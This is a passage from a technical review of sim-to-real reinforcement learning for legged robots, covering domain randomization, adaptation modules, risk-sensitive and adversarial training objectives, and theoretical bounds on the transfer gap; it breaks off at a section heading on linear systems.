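Kumar's team used the same two stages but kept one policy throughout. In simulation, an encoder network μ compresses 17 numbers that describe the conditions (the payload and its position, the strength of each motor, friction and terrain height) into 8. The policy π chooses the target joint angles from these 8 numbers, the robot's current state x and its previous action:

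$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t).$$

On the real robot e is unknown, so a second network, the adaptation module, estimates z from the states and actions of the last half second. It learns in simulation, where the true z is known. On the robot, the policy acts 100 times a second, but the adaptation module updates its estimate only 10 times a second because the A1's small computer cannot run it faster.

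The module can work because the joints do not go exactly where the policy sends them. On the A1, the torque at each joint is

$$\tau = 55\,(\hat q - q) - 0.8\,\dot q,$$

where q̂ is the target angle, q the actual angle and q̇ the joint's speed. A joint that needs 11 Nm to hold the robot up therefore comes to rest 0.2 radians short of its target. If a heavier load raises the torque to 12.2 Nm, the joint stops 0.22 radians short. But it also stops 0.22 radians short if the load is unchanged and the motor has only 90% of its normal strength. A standing robot can't tell these two cases apart from the joint angle, and it doesn't need to, because the remedy is the same: set the target a little further away.

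This is Kumar et al.'s argument for estimating z rather than the physical parameters. Their simulation tests, which used slightly wider ranges than training and redrew the conditions about once a second, support it.

| Method | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Policy that receives the true z | 76.2% |
| Policy with the adaptation module | 73.5% |
| Domain randomization only, no estimate of the conditions | 62.4% |
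| Policy that receives estimates of the 17 physical parameters | 56.5% |
| Same policy as in the second row, adaptation switched off | 52.1% |
| Policy that searches for the best z by trial runs | 41.7% |

The adaptation module provided nearly all the benefit of knowing the conditions exactly. Estimating the physical parameters did worse than ignoring them, which fits the trouble Valassakis and colleagues had with explicit estimates on a robot arm. The test put the method that searches by trial runs at a disadvantage, because the conditions changed long before it could finish.

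On the real A1, success rates were:

| Surface or obstacle | Success |
|---|---|
| Sand, mud and dirt | no failures |
| Tall vegetation or a bush | 100% |
| Memory-foam mattress, uneven foam | 100% |
| Oily plastic sheet, with plastic on the feet | 90% |
| 15 cm step down | 80% |
| Pile of cement, pile of pebbles | 80% |
| Stairs on a hiking trail | 70% |

The simulated terrain had no sinking or shifting ground, stairs, or plants. The robot also carried up to 12 kg, equal to its own weight, although it had trained with at most 6 kg. Indoors, the team ran five trials of each task and compared the policy with the manufacturer's controller, which struggled on uneven foam and began to sag under an 8 kg load. With adaptation switched off, the robot rarely fell under heavy loads but stopped moving forward.

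To protect the robot, Kumar's team ran the policy trained with randomization alone only in simulation, so the real tests lack the comparison that matters most for domain randomization. Testing the adaptive policy with adaptation switched off is a poor substitute, because that policy was trained to rely on an estimate it no longer received. In simulation, it did worse than plain randomization. The real tests show that this policy needed the adaptation module, but not how well a policy trained without one could have done.

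### From rigid ground to mud and snow

Lee's simulator contained only rigid ground. Simulating mud, snow or plants well enough would have been far too slow for a method that needs millions of steps. The team nevertheless drove two generations of the ANYmal through mud, sand, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water, without adjusting the policy between places. They compared it with a strong conventional controller in a forest:

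| Ground | Speed, learned policy | Speed, conventional controller | Energy use, learned policy | Energy use, conventional controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moss | 0.45 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Mud | 0.34 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Vegetation | 0.25 m/s | no result | 1.23 | no result |

Energy use here is the mechanical power that the motors deliver, divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed. The table overstates the conventional controller's performance because it covers only the stretches that controller walked successfully. It often fell, and an operator had to set it upright. The learned policy never failed in these experiments, nor when it drove two robots through four 60-minute missions in an underground robotics competition. Lee's team gave no speeds for snow and showed only that the robot could walk on it.

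The team also tested the robot with a 10 kg payload, nearly a quarter of its weight, although they had never simulated one. With it, the robot still climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm, while the conventional controller could not climb any.

The reconstructed information suggests why training on rigid ground was enough. When the robot pushed through dense vegetation, the network's output indicated an outside force opposing its motion. When it carried the payload, the output indicated a force pressing down. The simulator contained neither plants nor payloads, but it did apply random forces to the body, and the policy responded to the real effects as it had learned to respond to those forces. Soft ground probably works in a similar way, because a foot that sinks resembles a foot that lands lower than expected, which happened often on the simulated hills and steps. The policy could thus handle unfamiliar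 materials whose effects on its legs and body resembled something in the training simulations. This is little evidence that it can handle dangers unlike anything in those simulations, and Lee and colleagues note that their blind robot will walk off a cliff if commanded to.

Staying upright is also easier than walking well. The robot used nearly three times as much energy for its weight and speed in vegetation as on moss, and its policy, trained on rigid ground, had no chance to learn a gait suited to sinking feet. Choi and co-authors (2023), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion on Deformable Terrain*, added soft ground to the training simulator. According to *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface* (2026), they focused on keeping the contact calculations stable and fast enough for reinforcement learning, the problem that had kept Lee's team on rigid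 ground. With such a model, designers can randomize softness as they do friction, so a policy can train on sinking ground instead of encountering it only as a disturbance. Lee's figures suggest that this should improve speed and energy use more than it reduces falls.

Researchers are still studying how robots can walk on soft ground. The lunar study trains a four-legged robot on a model of loose grains, which earlier researchers built by pushing a thin plate through such material and measuring its resistance. *MILD* (2026) applies terrain modelling to two-legged walking on deformable surfaces, and *GM-Loco* (2026) concerns humanoids on granular ground. Two-legged robots have fewer feet to catch themselves with, so they may benefit more from training on realistic soft ground than the ANYmal did.

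### The case against randomizing the robot

All these projects randomized something, but Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) argue in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* that dynamics randomization is neither necessary nor sufficient in some settings. They trained the Laikago, another four-legged robot, to walk, trot and pace in a single simulator with fixed physics. In pacing, the two legs on the same side swing together. All three gaits worked on the real robot without further training, although another team had found that policies for the same robot and similar gaits did not transfer directly.

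The policies were robust even though they had trained without variation. When trotting, the real robot could carry an extra 10 kg and tolerate 16 ms of delay, close to the 9 kg and 17 ms measured in simulation. Pacing transferred less well, as the real robot could carry an extra 8 kg, compared with 20 kg in simulation. The team tested only one policy per gait on the robot to protect the hardware.

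Xie's team then looked for design choices that had made the other team's policies fail. One was stiff motor control. The controller multiplies the distance between a joint's target and its actual angle by a gain, which was 55 on the A1 and 40 on Xie's robot. With a gain of 40, the joint lags well behind its target, so the policy in effect commands a force, and the leg gives if the foot lands too early. With a gain of 160, the leg goes to its target almost regardless of what it hits. The other choice was to leave the body's velocity out of the policy's inputs, though a pacing robot needs it to avoid tipping sideways. The team trained policies with each choice, both with and without randomizing mass, inertia, gain and delay, and measured the largest disturbance each policy could survive in simulation.

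| Policy | Extra mass | Delay | Sideways push | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing, default design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | worked |
| Pacing without velocity | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | failed |
| Pacing without velocity, randomized | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | failed |
| Trotting, default design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | worked |
| Trotting with stiff motors | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | failed |
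| Trotting with stiff motors, randomized | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | failed |

Randomization did not fix either design. It made the policies more tolerant of long delays, but this was unnecessary on the Laikago, whose delay was under 4 ms. It also mostly made the policies worse at withstanding pushes and extra mass. With the default design, it reduced the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s.

Delay was the exception. When Xie's team randomized only the delay, by up to 20 ms, the policy handled a 32 ms delay both in simulation and on the robot. They recommend testing in simulation which errors make a policy fail, and randomizing only those.

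Xie's team did not fully test randomization, however. Their networks had no memory, so they could not adapt to varied physics as the policies of Lee and Kumar could. The team also trained every policy for the same limited number of steps, although randomized training usually takes longer. The tasks were mild, with the real robot walking up slopes of at most 4° and down slopes of at most 6°. The team acknowledges that policies with memory need randomization to cope with challenging terrain, but points out that projects using such policies vary the surroundings more than the robot.

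Their results therefore conflict less with the other studies than they seem to. The Laikago had soft motors, accurately measured masses and almost no delay. The Minitaur's delay was at least four times as long, and randomization helped there. Peng's robot arm also did much worse when trained without variation in timing. Tan and Hwangbo both found that randomization could not make up for a bad motor model, which agrees with Xie's point that randomization is not sufficient. Together, the experiments support modelling the robot as accurately as possible and varying mainly what can't be known in advance, such as the ground, the load and disturbances.

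Recent projects still combine all of these methods. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 in 4,096 parallel simulations. It varied friction, bounciness, body mass, and starting positions and speeds by 5 to 20%, and it used a learned motor network like Hwangbo's. Policies trained before the network was added had significant trouble on the real robot. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to copy human movements from computer-generated videos. It used a teacher with full access to the simulator and a student with a short history of readings. It randomized friction, mass, controller gains, motor strength and delay, and added pushes. Comparisons on real robots that remove one randomization at a time seem to be rare for machines like these, so designers of humanoids still have to rely largely on what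 Tan and Xie measured on much simpler robots.

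## Training for the average simulator or for the worst one

Nearly all the projects so far trained a policy to earn the highest average return across the randomized simulators. Surveys as recent as *Physical AI* use the same objective. But a policy with a high average return can still fail disastrously in rare cases, even ones it encountered in training.

Suppose a walking robot can reach its goal by a shortcut across a metal plate or by a detour around it. The detour scores 0. The shortcut saves time and scores 1, except in the 1% of simulators where the plate is so slippery that the robot falls and scores −50. The shortcut's average score is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49, so a policy trained for the average score takes the shortcut.

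The detour wins on three other measures. The mean over the worst tenth of simulators, a quantity that researchers call the conditional value at risk, counts only the unfavourable end of the distribution. For the shortcut, that tenth consists of the 1% with a slippery plate and another 9% in which it scores 1, so the mean is (0.01 × (−50) + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = −4.1. The worst-case score is simply −50. Regret is the gap between the best return that any policy could get in a simulator and the return that this policy gets there:

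$$\text{regret}(\theta,\xi)=\max_{\theta'}J(\theta',\xi)-J(\theta,\xi).$$

The shortcut's largest regret is 50, because the detour would have avoided the whole loss. The detour's largest regret is 1, the extra time it takes when the plate is safe.

| Measure | Shortcut | Detour | Check the plate first, at no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.49 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Mean over the worst tenth | −4.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
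| Worst case | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 50 | 1 | 0 |

In the last column, the robot can tell whether the plate is slippery before stepping on it. It takes the shortcut when that is safe and the detour when it isn't, which is the best choice by every measure. The measures rank the choices differently only when the robot has to choose without knowing which simulator it is in. If checking lowers the score by 0.1, the average is still 0.89 and the mean over the worst tenth is 0.8. Always taking the detour without checking is then better only by the worst-case score, because checking a slippery plate scores −0.1.

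Even an unreliable clue helps. The shortcut is better on average only while the probability of a slippery plate is below 1/51, or about 2%. That probability starts at 1%, so a clue that is twice as likely on a slippery plate as on a safe one is enough to make the robot go round. A policy with memory can therefore behave quite cautiously even when it trains for the average, if the clue arrives before the robot falls.

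More training cannot solve the problem if the policy has no clue about which simulator it is in. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) proves this for two simulators that look identical to the policy but require different actions, where the wrong action has a regret of at least δ. A policy that picks the first simulator's correct action with probability p has a regret of at least (1 − p)δ in that simulator and pδ in the other, so its worst-case regret is at least δ/2.

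Training for the average makes a policy cautious rather than bold when difficult simulators are common, as in the smaller steps of Mordatch's humanoid. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across very different dynamics may behave conservatively even on the standard robot. Training for the average gives a policy too little reason to avoid a danger mainly when that danger is too rare to affect the average much.

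### What the average assumes

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) compare these objectives with decision theorists' rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. They interpret uniform randomization as an application of the principle of insufficient reason, which they trace to Laplace and which treats all possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to think one likelier than another. Training for the worst case corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, and minimizing the largest regret corresponds to a rule of Leonard Savage's.

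Which simulators count as "equally likely" depends on the scale used for sampling. Peng's team made low friction far more common by drawing it evenly on a logarithmic scale instead of an ordinary one. Muratore and colleagues suggest reading the distribution as a statement of uncertainty about the real robot. If it matched the designers' beliefs, and the rewards matched what they cared about, it would be hard to object to maximizing the average. But randomization ranges are often set for other reasons. Akkaya's automatic procedure widened the range of gravity far beyond plausible values because the policy could cope with it. The share of simulators that contain a hazard may then be a poor guide to how often the real robot will meet it.

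Designers can make the average more cautious by simulating slippery plates more often or by raising the penalty for a fall. In the example, any penalty above 99 is enough. Dennis and colleagues construct a case where changing the probabilities does not help. One steady policy scores 75 in all five simulators. Five risky policies each score 100 in four simulators and 0 in the fifth, which is different for each policy. With equal probabilities, each risky policy averages 80. Whatever the probabilities, the mean of their five averages is still 80, so at least one of them averages more than the steady policy. Minimizing the largest regret selects the steady policy, whose regret is at most 25, compared with 100 for the others. A harsher penalty would also fix this case, since scoring failures at −100 would reduce the risky policies' average from 80 to 60.

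The maximin rule has the opposite weakness. If one policy scores 0 in both of two simulators and another scores 100 in one and −1 in the other, maximin selects the first, which is 100 points worse in one simulator and only 1 point better in the other.

### Training on the worst runs

Rajeswaran and colleagues designed their algorithm, EPOpt, to improve the bad end of the distribution. It repeats four steps:

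1. Draw 240 simulators from the distribution.
2. Run the policy once in each and record the return.
3. Keep only the worst runs, a fraction ε of the total.
4. Update the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on those runs alone.

Setting ε to 1 gives standard domain randomization, and a very small ε approaches training for the worst case. The team trained for 200 rounds and kept every run for the first 100, because discarding the good runs from the start made learning unstable. They then tested the simulated hopper over a grid of physical parameters.

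| Runs kept for training | Mean return | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Worst half | 3,122 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Worst fifth | 3,097 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Worst tenth | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Worst twentieth | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Training on the worst tenth reduced the mean by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. A return above about 2,500 roughly means that the hopper kept moving forward without falling for the whole episode. By that standard, the policy trained for the average fell in more than a quarter of the tests, and the one trained on the worst tenth fell in fewer than a tenth. Training on the worst half did not help, and training on the worst twentieth reduced the mean by 10% without further raising the 10th percentile.

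Training on the worst tenth can still favour a policy that leads to disaster, if the disaster is rare enough. If only 0.1% of plates are slippery, the shortcut's mean over the worst tenth is +0.49, so this measure favours it too. EPOpt also learns from a disaster only if it encounters one, and a hazard that occurs in 0.1% of simulators is absent from about 79% of batches of 240. Because each simulator gets only one run, the algorithm can't distinguish a difficult simulator from an unlucky start in an easy one.

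### Training against an adversary

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a second network to create bad conditions rather than wait for them to turn up. This adversary applies forces to chosen points on the simulated robot, such as the hopper's foot, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. Training alternates between improving the policy against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed policy. The forces stand in for modelling errors. Extra friction, for example, acts like a force opposing the motion at the point of contact.

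The adversary's forces exploit the policy's weaknesses, unlike the random pushes in the robot hand's training. In one task, a cart had to balance a pole. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have recovered by slowing down.

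In tests without the adversary, the best policy trained this way scored 7% higher than an ordinary policy on a simulated cheetah and 8% higher on a two-legged walker. On the hopper and a swimming robot, it scored about 1% lower. The method therefore did little harm to average performance, and its policies also handled changes in mass and friction better. But the ordinary policies had trained in one simulator with fixed physics, so the experiment does not show that an adversary works better than domain randomization. All the tests were also in simulation. Akkaya's team had found random networks more useful than trained opponents.

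A strong adversary can make the task impossible. Dennis and colleagues trained a hopper against one, raising the adversary's strength from a tenth of the robot's to equal over 300 rounds. The hopper's return then fell to zero and stayed there. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that most methods of this kind assume someone has already chosen sensible limits for the adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites later findings that the training can be unstable even on simple linear problems and has no explicit measure of risk.

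### Looking for failures that another policy can avoid

Dennis and colleagues use regret to keep the adversary from setting impossible tasks. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together: the policy, a rival policy that attempts the same task, and a designer that builds the training environments. Each round has four steps:

1. The designer builds an environment.
2. The policy and the rival each attempt it several times.
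3. The algorithm estimates regret as the rival's best return minus the policy's average return.
4. Training adjusts the designer and the rival to increase this regret, and the policy to reduce it.

The designer gains nothing from an impossible environment, because both policies fail in it. If the reward includes a bonus for speed, the rival scores highest on easy tasks, so the designer does best with the easiest environment that the policy can't yet solve. As the policy improves, the environments have to become harder. Dennis and colleagues prove that the policy minimizes its largest regret if the three networks reach an equilibrium and the rival and the designer play their best joint response to the policy, but they acknowledge that training may never reach an equilibrium.

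The main test of PAIRED used grid mazes. The designer placed the start, the goal and up to 50 walls, and the policy could see only the 5 × 5 block of squares ahead of it. In later tests on mazes designed by people, PAIRED's policies solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a second maze in 18%, compared with 10% and 0% for policies trained against an ordinary adversary. Domain randomization scored 0% on both. Walls placed at random almost never form long corridors, so its policies had very little practice with them.

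The loss in average performance is unclear because the PAIRED paper does not report an average over randomly generated mazes. PAIRED and randomization both did well on the two easiest tests, which only scattered different numbers of walls, and this suggests that the loss was small. In the paper's example with five simulators, choosing by regret lowers the average from 80 points to 75. PAIRED also has to train three networks instead of one.

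### Tail risk on real robots

Since then, several groups have applied these ideas to robots. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains an attacker to disturb a humanoid when its policy is most vulnerable. The policy and the attacker train alternately, and the resulting skills run on real humanoids. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, combine an adversary with a sampling rule that favours the simulators in which the current policy does badly. They designed the method partly to avoid the overly cautious policies that earlier methods produced.

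In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) measured both the benefit and the drawback on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Their training maximizes the average return, so good runs still contribute to learning, but it also requires the mean return over the worst runs to stay above a threshold that rises as the policy improves. The policies trained on simulated flat ground with slightly varied joint control and noisy sensors. The team then tested the real robot with these policies on flat ground, a ramp, and artificial grass with soft 11 cm football cones hidden underneath.

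| Training | Reward per second, flat ground | Success on the ramp | Success on the grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | 1.35 | 30% | 55% |
| With a constraint on the worst 25% of runs | 1.31 | 70% | 60% |
| With a constraint on the worst 5% of runs | 1.05 | 55% | 85% |

The milder constraint reduced reward on flat ground by 3% and more than doubled the success rate on the ramp. The stricter one reduced reward by 22% and worked best on the grass. It also caused a new kind of failure, in which the robot's steps were too short to climb the ramp. This happened in 30% of trials. The team reports 15 trials for each result, although success rates in multiples of 5% fit 20 trials better. With either number, the gain on the ramp is fairly convincing, but the gain on the grass could be partly due to chance.

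Because no single risk level was best everywhere, Zeng and Dixit also let the Go2 choose among its three policies as it walked. It tried each one briefly, then favoured those with the highest rewards, with some allowance for uncertainty. On flat ground and on the ramp, it settled on the highest-reward policy within about two minutes. On the grass, it rejected the most cautious policy for earning less reward, even though that policy had stayed upright most often. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that this method does not account for the risk of failure.

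## What the theory guarantees and what it assumes

A theorem can cover every policy trained in a given way, as long as its assumptions hold, while experiments show how particular policies did on particular robots. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, prove limits on how much a policy trained for the average return can lose on the real system.

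### The formal model

In the model, an episode lasts H steps and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed H. The simulators share the same states, actions and rewards, and differ only in their transition probabilities, the chance of each possible next state after each action. Each training episode uses one randomly drawn simulator, as usual, and here all simulators are equally likely. The policy observes only the state. Researchers call this a latent Markov decision process because the identity of the simulator is latent, or hidden. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

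Chen and colleagues assume that training succeeds perfectly, so that it finds the policy with the highest average return among all policies that can use their full history. They also assume that the real system, ξ*, is one of the simulators in the class, though nobody knows which. The sim-to-real gap of a policy π is then

$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\xi^*)-J(\pi,\xi^*),$$

which is its regret in the real system. This is a strict standard, because the best policy for the real system acts correctly from the first step, while the transferred policy has to spend time finding out where it is. The gap can never exceed H, so a bound is informative only if it is smaller than H.

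### How large the gap can be

The bounds depend on a travel time, D. In every simulator, the robot must be able to get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, if it takes the quickest route. With M simulators in the class, the gap is then at most of order

$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}.$$

"Of order" means the formula leaves out a constant factor. The bound grows roughly with the square root of H, so it shrinks relative to the maximum return as episodes get longer. The table gives the bound's size for 10 simulators and a travel time of 5 steps, with the constant set to 1. The durations are for a robot that acts 100 times a second, as Kumar's four-legged robot did.

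| Steps in the episode | Duration | Bound divided by the maximum return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 seconds | 15 |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 1.9 |
| 380,000 | 63 minutes | 1.0 |
| 10 million | 28 hours | 0.21 |
| 1 billion | 116 days | 0.024 |

Below about 380,000 steps, the bound is larger than H and gives no information. For OpenAI's robot hand, which acted every 80 ms, that many steps would take more than eight hours. The policies in the experiments did far better than the bound, which is possible because it has to hold for the worst possible class of 10 simulators. The bound is mainly useful for showing that the loss per step goes to zero as episodes get longer. Policies without memory and policies trained in a single wrong simulator have no such guarantee.

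No policy can improve on the square-root growth in general. Chen and colleagues show that for any policy, there is a class of M simulators, and a choice of the real one among them, for which the gap is at least of order √(DMH). This result requires at least 100 simulators. With 100 simulators, a travel time of 40 steps and a million-step episode, the upper-bound formula is about 2,700 times as large as this lower bound.

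The gap can grow much more slowly if the simulators are easy to tell apart. The condition is that for every pair of simulators, there is at least one state and action after which the probabilities of the next states differ by a total of at least δ. Suppose that a sliding box can stop in a near zone or a far zone, and that a certain push sends it to the far zone with probability 0.8 on a slippery floor and 0.2 on a rough one. The probabilities differ by 0.6 for each zone, so δ is 1.2. When the condition holds, the gap is at most of order

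$$\frac{D\,M^3\log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4},$$

where S is the number of states. This bound is poly-logarithmic in H, meaning that it grows only with a power of the logarithm of H, here the third. If an episode becomes a thousand times longer, the bound increases only a few times over, while the square-root bound increases more than thirtyfold. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, later tightened the analysis so that only one logarithm of H remains.

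The drawback is the factor 1/δ⁴. With 10 simulators, a travel time of 5 and a δ of 0.1, the formula gives 50 million before the logarithms are included, which is nearly six days of movement at 100 steps a second.

### A policy that identifies its simulator

It is hard to say what the trained policy does in detail, because the only known fact about it is that its average return is the highest possible. Chen and colleagues therefore construct a different policy that they can analyse, and then show that the trained one cannot be much worse. When the simulators are easy to tell apart, the constructed policy works as follows:

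1. Choose two of the simulators that are still possible, and find the state and action for which their predictions differ most.
2. Go to that state, take that action and record what happens. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
3. Discard whichever of the two simulators makes the recorded results less likely.
4. When only one simulator is left, follow the best policy for it until the episode ends.

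The quickest route to the chosen state depends on which simulator matches the real system, so the policy tries each simulator's route in turn, for up to 2D steps each. The real system's route takes at most D steps on average, so it reaches the state within 2D steps at least half the time. With 10 simulators and D = 5, one pass through all the routes takes at most 100 steps, and each observation takes at most about 200 steps on average.

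When some simulators are nearly identical, no policy can tell them apart quickly. The policy constructed for this case first acts as though it were in the simulator with the highest achievable long-run reward. It compares the states it reaches with the states that simulator predicts. After h steps, chance alone can produce a total discrepancy of about D√h. If the discrepancy is clearly larger, the policy discards the simulator and switches to the one with the next highest reward.

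This policy does not need to identify the simulator that matches the real system, and it may never do so. As long as the chosen simulator's predictions remain accurate, the policy earns about as much reward as that simulator predicts, which is at least as much as the best policy could earn in the real system. The losses from up to M simulators add up to about D√(MH), ignoring a logarithmic factor.

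The last step uses the constructed policy to bound the trained policy's gap. If the constructed policy has a gap of at most C in every simulator, its average gap is also at most C. The trained policy's average gap can't be larger, because training maximizes the average return. No gap is negative, so the trained policy's gap in any single simulator is at most M × C, which it reaches only if its gap in every other simulator is zero.

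For example, suppose the walking robot that had to choose between a shortcut and a detour has a class of 100 simulators, one of which has a slippery plate. The detour's regret is at most 1 in every simulator, so the policy trained for the average has an average regret of at most 1 and can lose at most 100 in any one simulator. That policy takes the shortcut and loses 50 on the slippery plate. Multiplying D√(MH) by M gives the M³ under the square root in the general bound, so much of the bound's size comes from training for the average.

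### Traps

Both constructed policies assume that the robot can always recover from a mistake. It loses some time if it tries a wrong route or acts on the wrong simulator, but it can get back. If the class contains traps, states from which the robot cannot recover, no finite travel time D exists, and Chen and colleagues prove that the gap can then grow in proportion to H.

The example is equivalent to a choice between M doors. One door leads to a room that pays a reward of 1 at every step, and the others lead to rooms that pay nothing. No room has an exit, and each simulator has a different winning door. The policy has no information about which door wins when it chooses, and it cannot use what it learns afterwards. With ten doors, it guesses wrong 90% of the time, so its expected gap is about 0.9H. Memory and further training do not help.

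Chen and colleagues call the assumption natural, since a robot arm can move from one position to another in a fixed time. This is reasonable for an arm moving through empty space, but many robot tasks include states the robot cannot leave. OpenAI's robot hand cannot pick up its block after dropping it. A walking robot that falls is stuck unless it can stand up, as Hwangbo's robot could.

Damage to the robot is another kind of trap. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained a controller to swing up a pendulum by driving the cart that carries it. Their first version worked in simulation, but on the real cart it switched the motor between −10 and 10 volts so abruptly that it broke a plastic wheel within two seconds.

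In principle, a person who picks up the robot after each fall removes the trap, because the robot can then reach every state again. But the rescue counts as travel time, so a five-minute rescue at 100 steps a second makes D 30,000. The horizon at which the general bound becomes informative grows with the square of D. With 10 simulators, it would be about 30 trillion steps, or more than 9,000 years.

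### How often the randomizer comes near the truth

Friction and mass vary continuously, so a real randomizer has infinitely many possible simulators and almost never draws the exact real one. Chen and colleagues handle this by requiring that similar simulators give the trained policy similar returns. The gap is then at most of order

$$\frac{D\sqrt{d\,H\log(HN)}}{\nu_\varepsilon}+L\varepsilon.$$

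Here ν_ε is the probability that the randomizer draws a simulator within distance ε of the real one, and L bounds how fast the policy's return can change with distance. The quantities d and N measure how much the simulators' predictions vary, and are used in place of the number of simulators.

The probability in the denominator matters most. Suppose five parameters affect the task, and the simulator is close enough to reality only if each falls in a window covering a tenth of its range. The chance of drawing such a simulator is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so the first term becomes 100,000 times larger. With D = d = 5 and ignoring the logarithm, the bound would become informative only after more than a trillion steps, or about 400 years at 100 steps a second. Each further parameter with such a window multiplies that time by 100.

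Parameters that hardly affect the return do not count, because the distance between simulators can be defined without them. Peng's team randomized 95 parameters for their robot arm, but probably far fewer had much effect on the return.

By this formula, doubling the width of all five ranges makes the first term 32 times larger. In experiments, however, wider ranges helped the robot hands but hurt the simulated pendulum. The formula allows for a trained policy that gives up performance near the real system for small gains everywhere else, which a real policy may not do. But if the range excludes everything close to the real system, the probability is zero and there is no guarantee.

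An example from the same paper shows that such a sacrifice can be the best choice for the average. Action A always earns 0.5 per step. Action B earns between 0 and 0.25 in all but one of the simulators, and 1 in the last. For episodes of 1,000 steps, the example uses 4,005 simulators. Trying B even once lowers the return by more than 0.25 in each of 4,004 simulators, a total of more than 1,001, and raises it by at most 500 in the last one. The policy with the highest average return therefore never tries B. If the last simulator is the real one, that policy loses half of the possible return, even though a single trial of B would have identified the real system.

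### When no simulator matches exactly

All of these bounds require the real system to be in the class, which is never exactly true of a robot. A weaker guarantee survives if some simulator comes close. Let Δ be the total variation distance between the real and simulated next-state probabilities, at the state and action where it is largest. It can be read as the greatest chance, in any one step, that the real system does something different from the simulator. Fickinger and colleagues prove a version of a standard result, the simulation lemma, for a policy that runs in both:

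$$|J_{\text{real}}-J_{\text{sim}}|\le H^2\Delta.$$

The chance that the two have diverged by step h is at most about hΔ, and once they have diverged, each step can change the return by at most 1. Summing over H steps bounds the difference in return by H²Δ.

The lemma applies both to the transferred policy and to the best policy for the real system, so the sim-to-real gap can exceed the gap in the nearby simulator by at most 2H²Δ. (The theorem in the paper has a factor of 4, but its proof gives 2.) Adding this term to Chen and colleagues' general bound extends it to a real system just outside the class.

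The extra term is smaller than H only if Δ is below 1/(2H). In an episode of 1,000 steps, this means the real system must differ from the simulator in fewer than 1 step in 2,000. At 380,000 steps, where the bound for 10 simulators starts to be useful, the limit is about 1 step in 760,000. Because that bound is useful only for long episodes, where Δ must be very small, the two bounds together are informative only when a simulator is almost perfect.

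Δ is the largest error over all states and actions, so a single state where the simulator is completely wrong, such as stepping on a loose cover that is solid in every simulator, raises Δ to 1. However, to predict the return of one policy, the proof of the lemma only requires the simulator to be accurate in the states that this policy visits in simulation. The simulator can be wrong about a staircase that the policy always avoids.

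### Fitting the distribution to recordings

Using recordings of the real system to choose the distribution of simulators can avoid the division by a tiny probability. DROPO does this, and Fickinger and colleagues analyse an idealized version that fits a bell-shaped distribution over the parameters. They prove that as the number of recordings grows, the distribution converges to the real parameter values and its spread shrinks to zero.

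The proof needs recordings that reveal every parameter, as well as a class that contains the real system. Recordings of boxes sliding to a stop, for example, reveal the friction but not the mass, because the mass cancels out of the formula for the sliding distance. From the sliding recordings, the method can only narrow the possibilities to a set of parameter values that explain them equally well. The estimated mass may be far from the truth, which matters if the robot later has to lift the box.

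The proof also requires that every recorded movement have at least a certain probability under every distribution the method considers. Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong requirement and show how to relax it. They argue that sudden changes in motion when a robot touches something are not a problem, since the theory only requires predictions to change smoothly with parameters such as mass and friction.

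With enough recordings, the fitted distribution puts more than half of its probability within any chosen distance of the real parameters, which tightens the bounds. For example, in a class of 10 simulators, uniform randomization draws the real one a tenth of the time. If the fitted distribution draws it at least half the time, the factor of 10 from the averaging argument falls to 2. For a travel time of 5, the bound then becomes informative after about 11,700 steps (about two minutes) instead of 380,000 (about an hour).

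The theorem does not give the number of recordings needed. It implies that if the class contains the real system and informative data is unlimited, randomization eventually becomes system identification, which is consistent with the pendulum experiment of Rizvi and Tomar. If the real system is outside the class, the method converges to the distributions that best explain the recordings, and only the simulation lemma limits the remaining loss.

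### Linear systems with continuous actions

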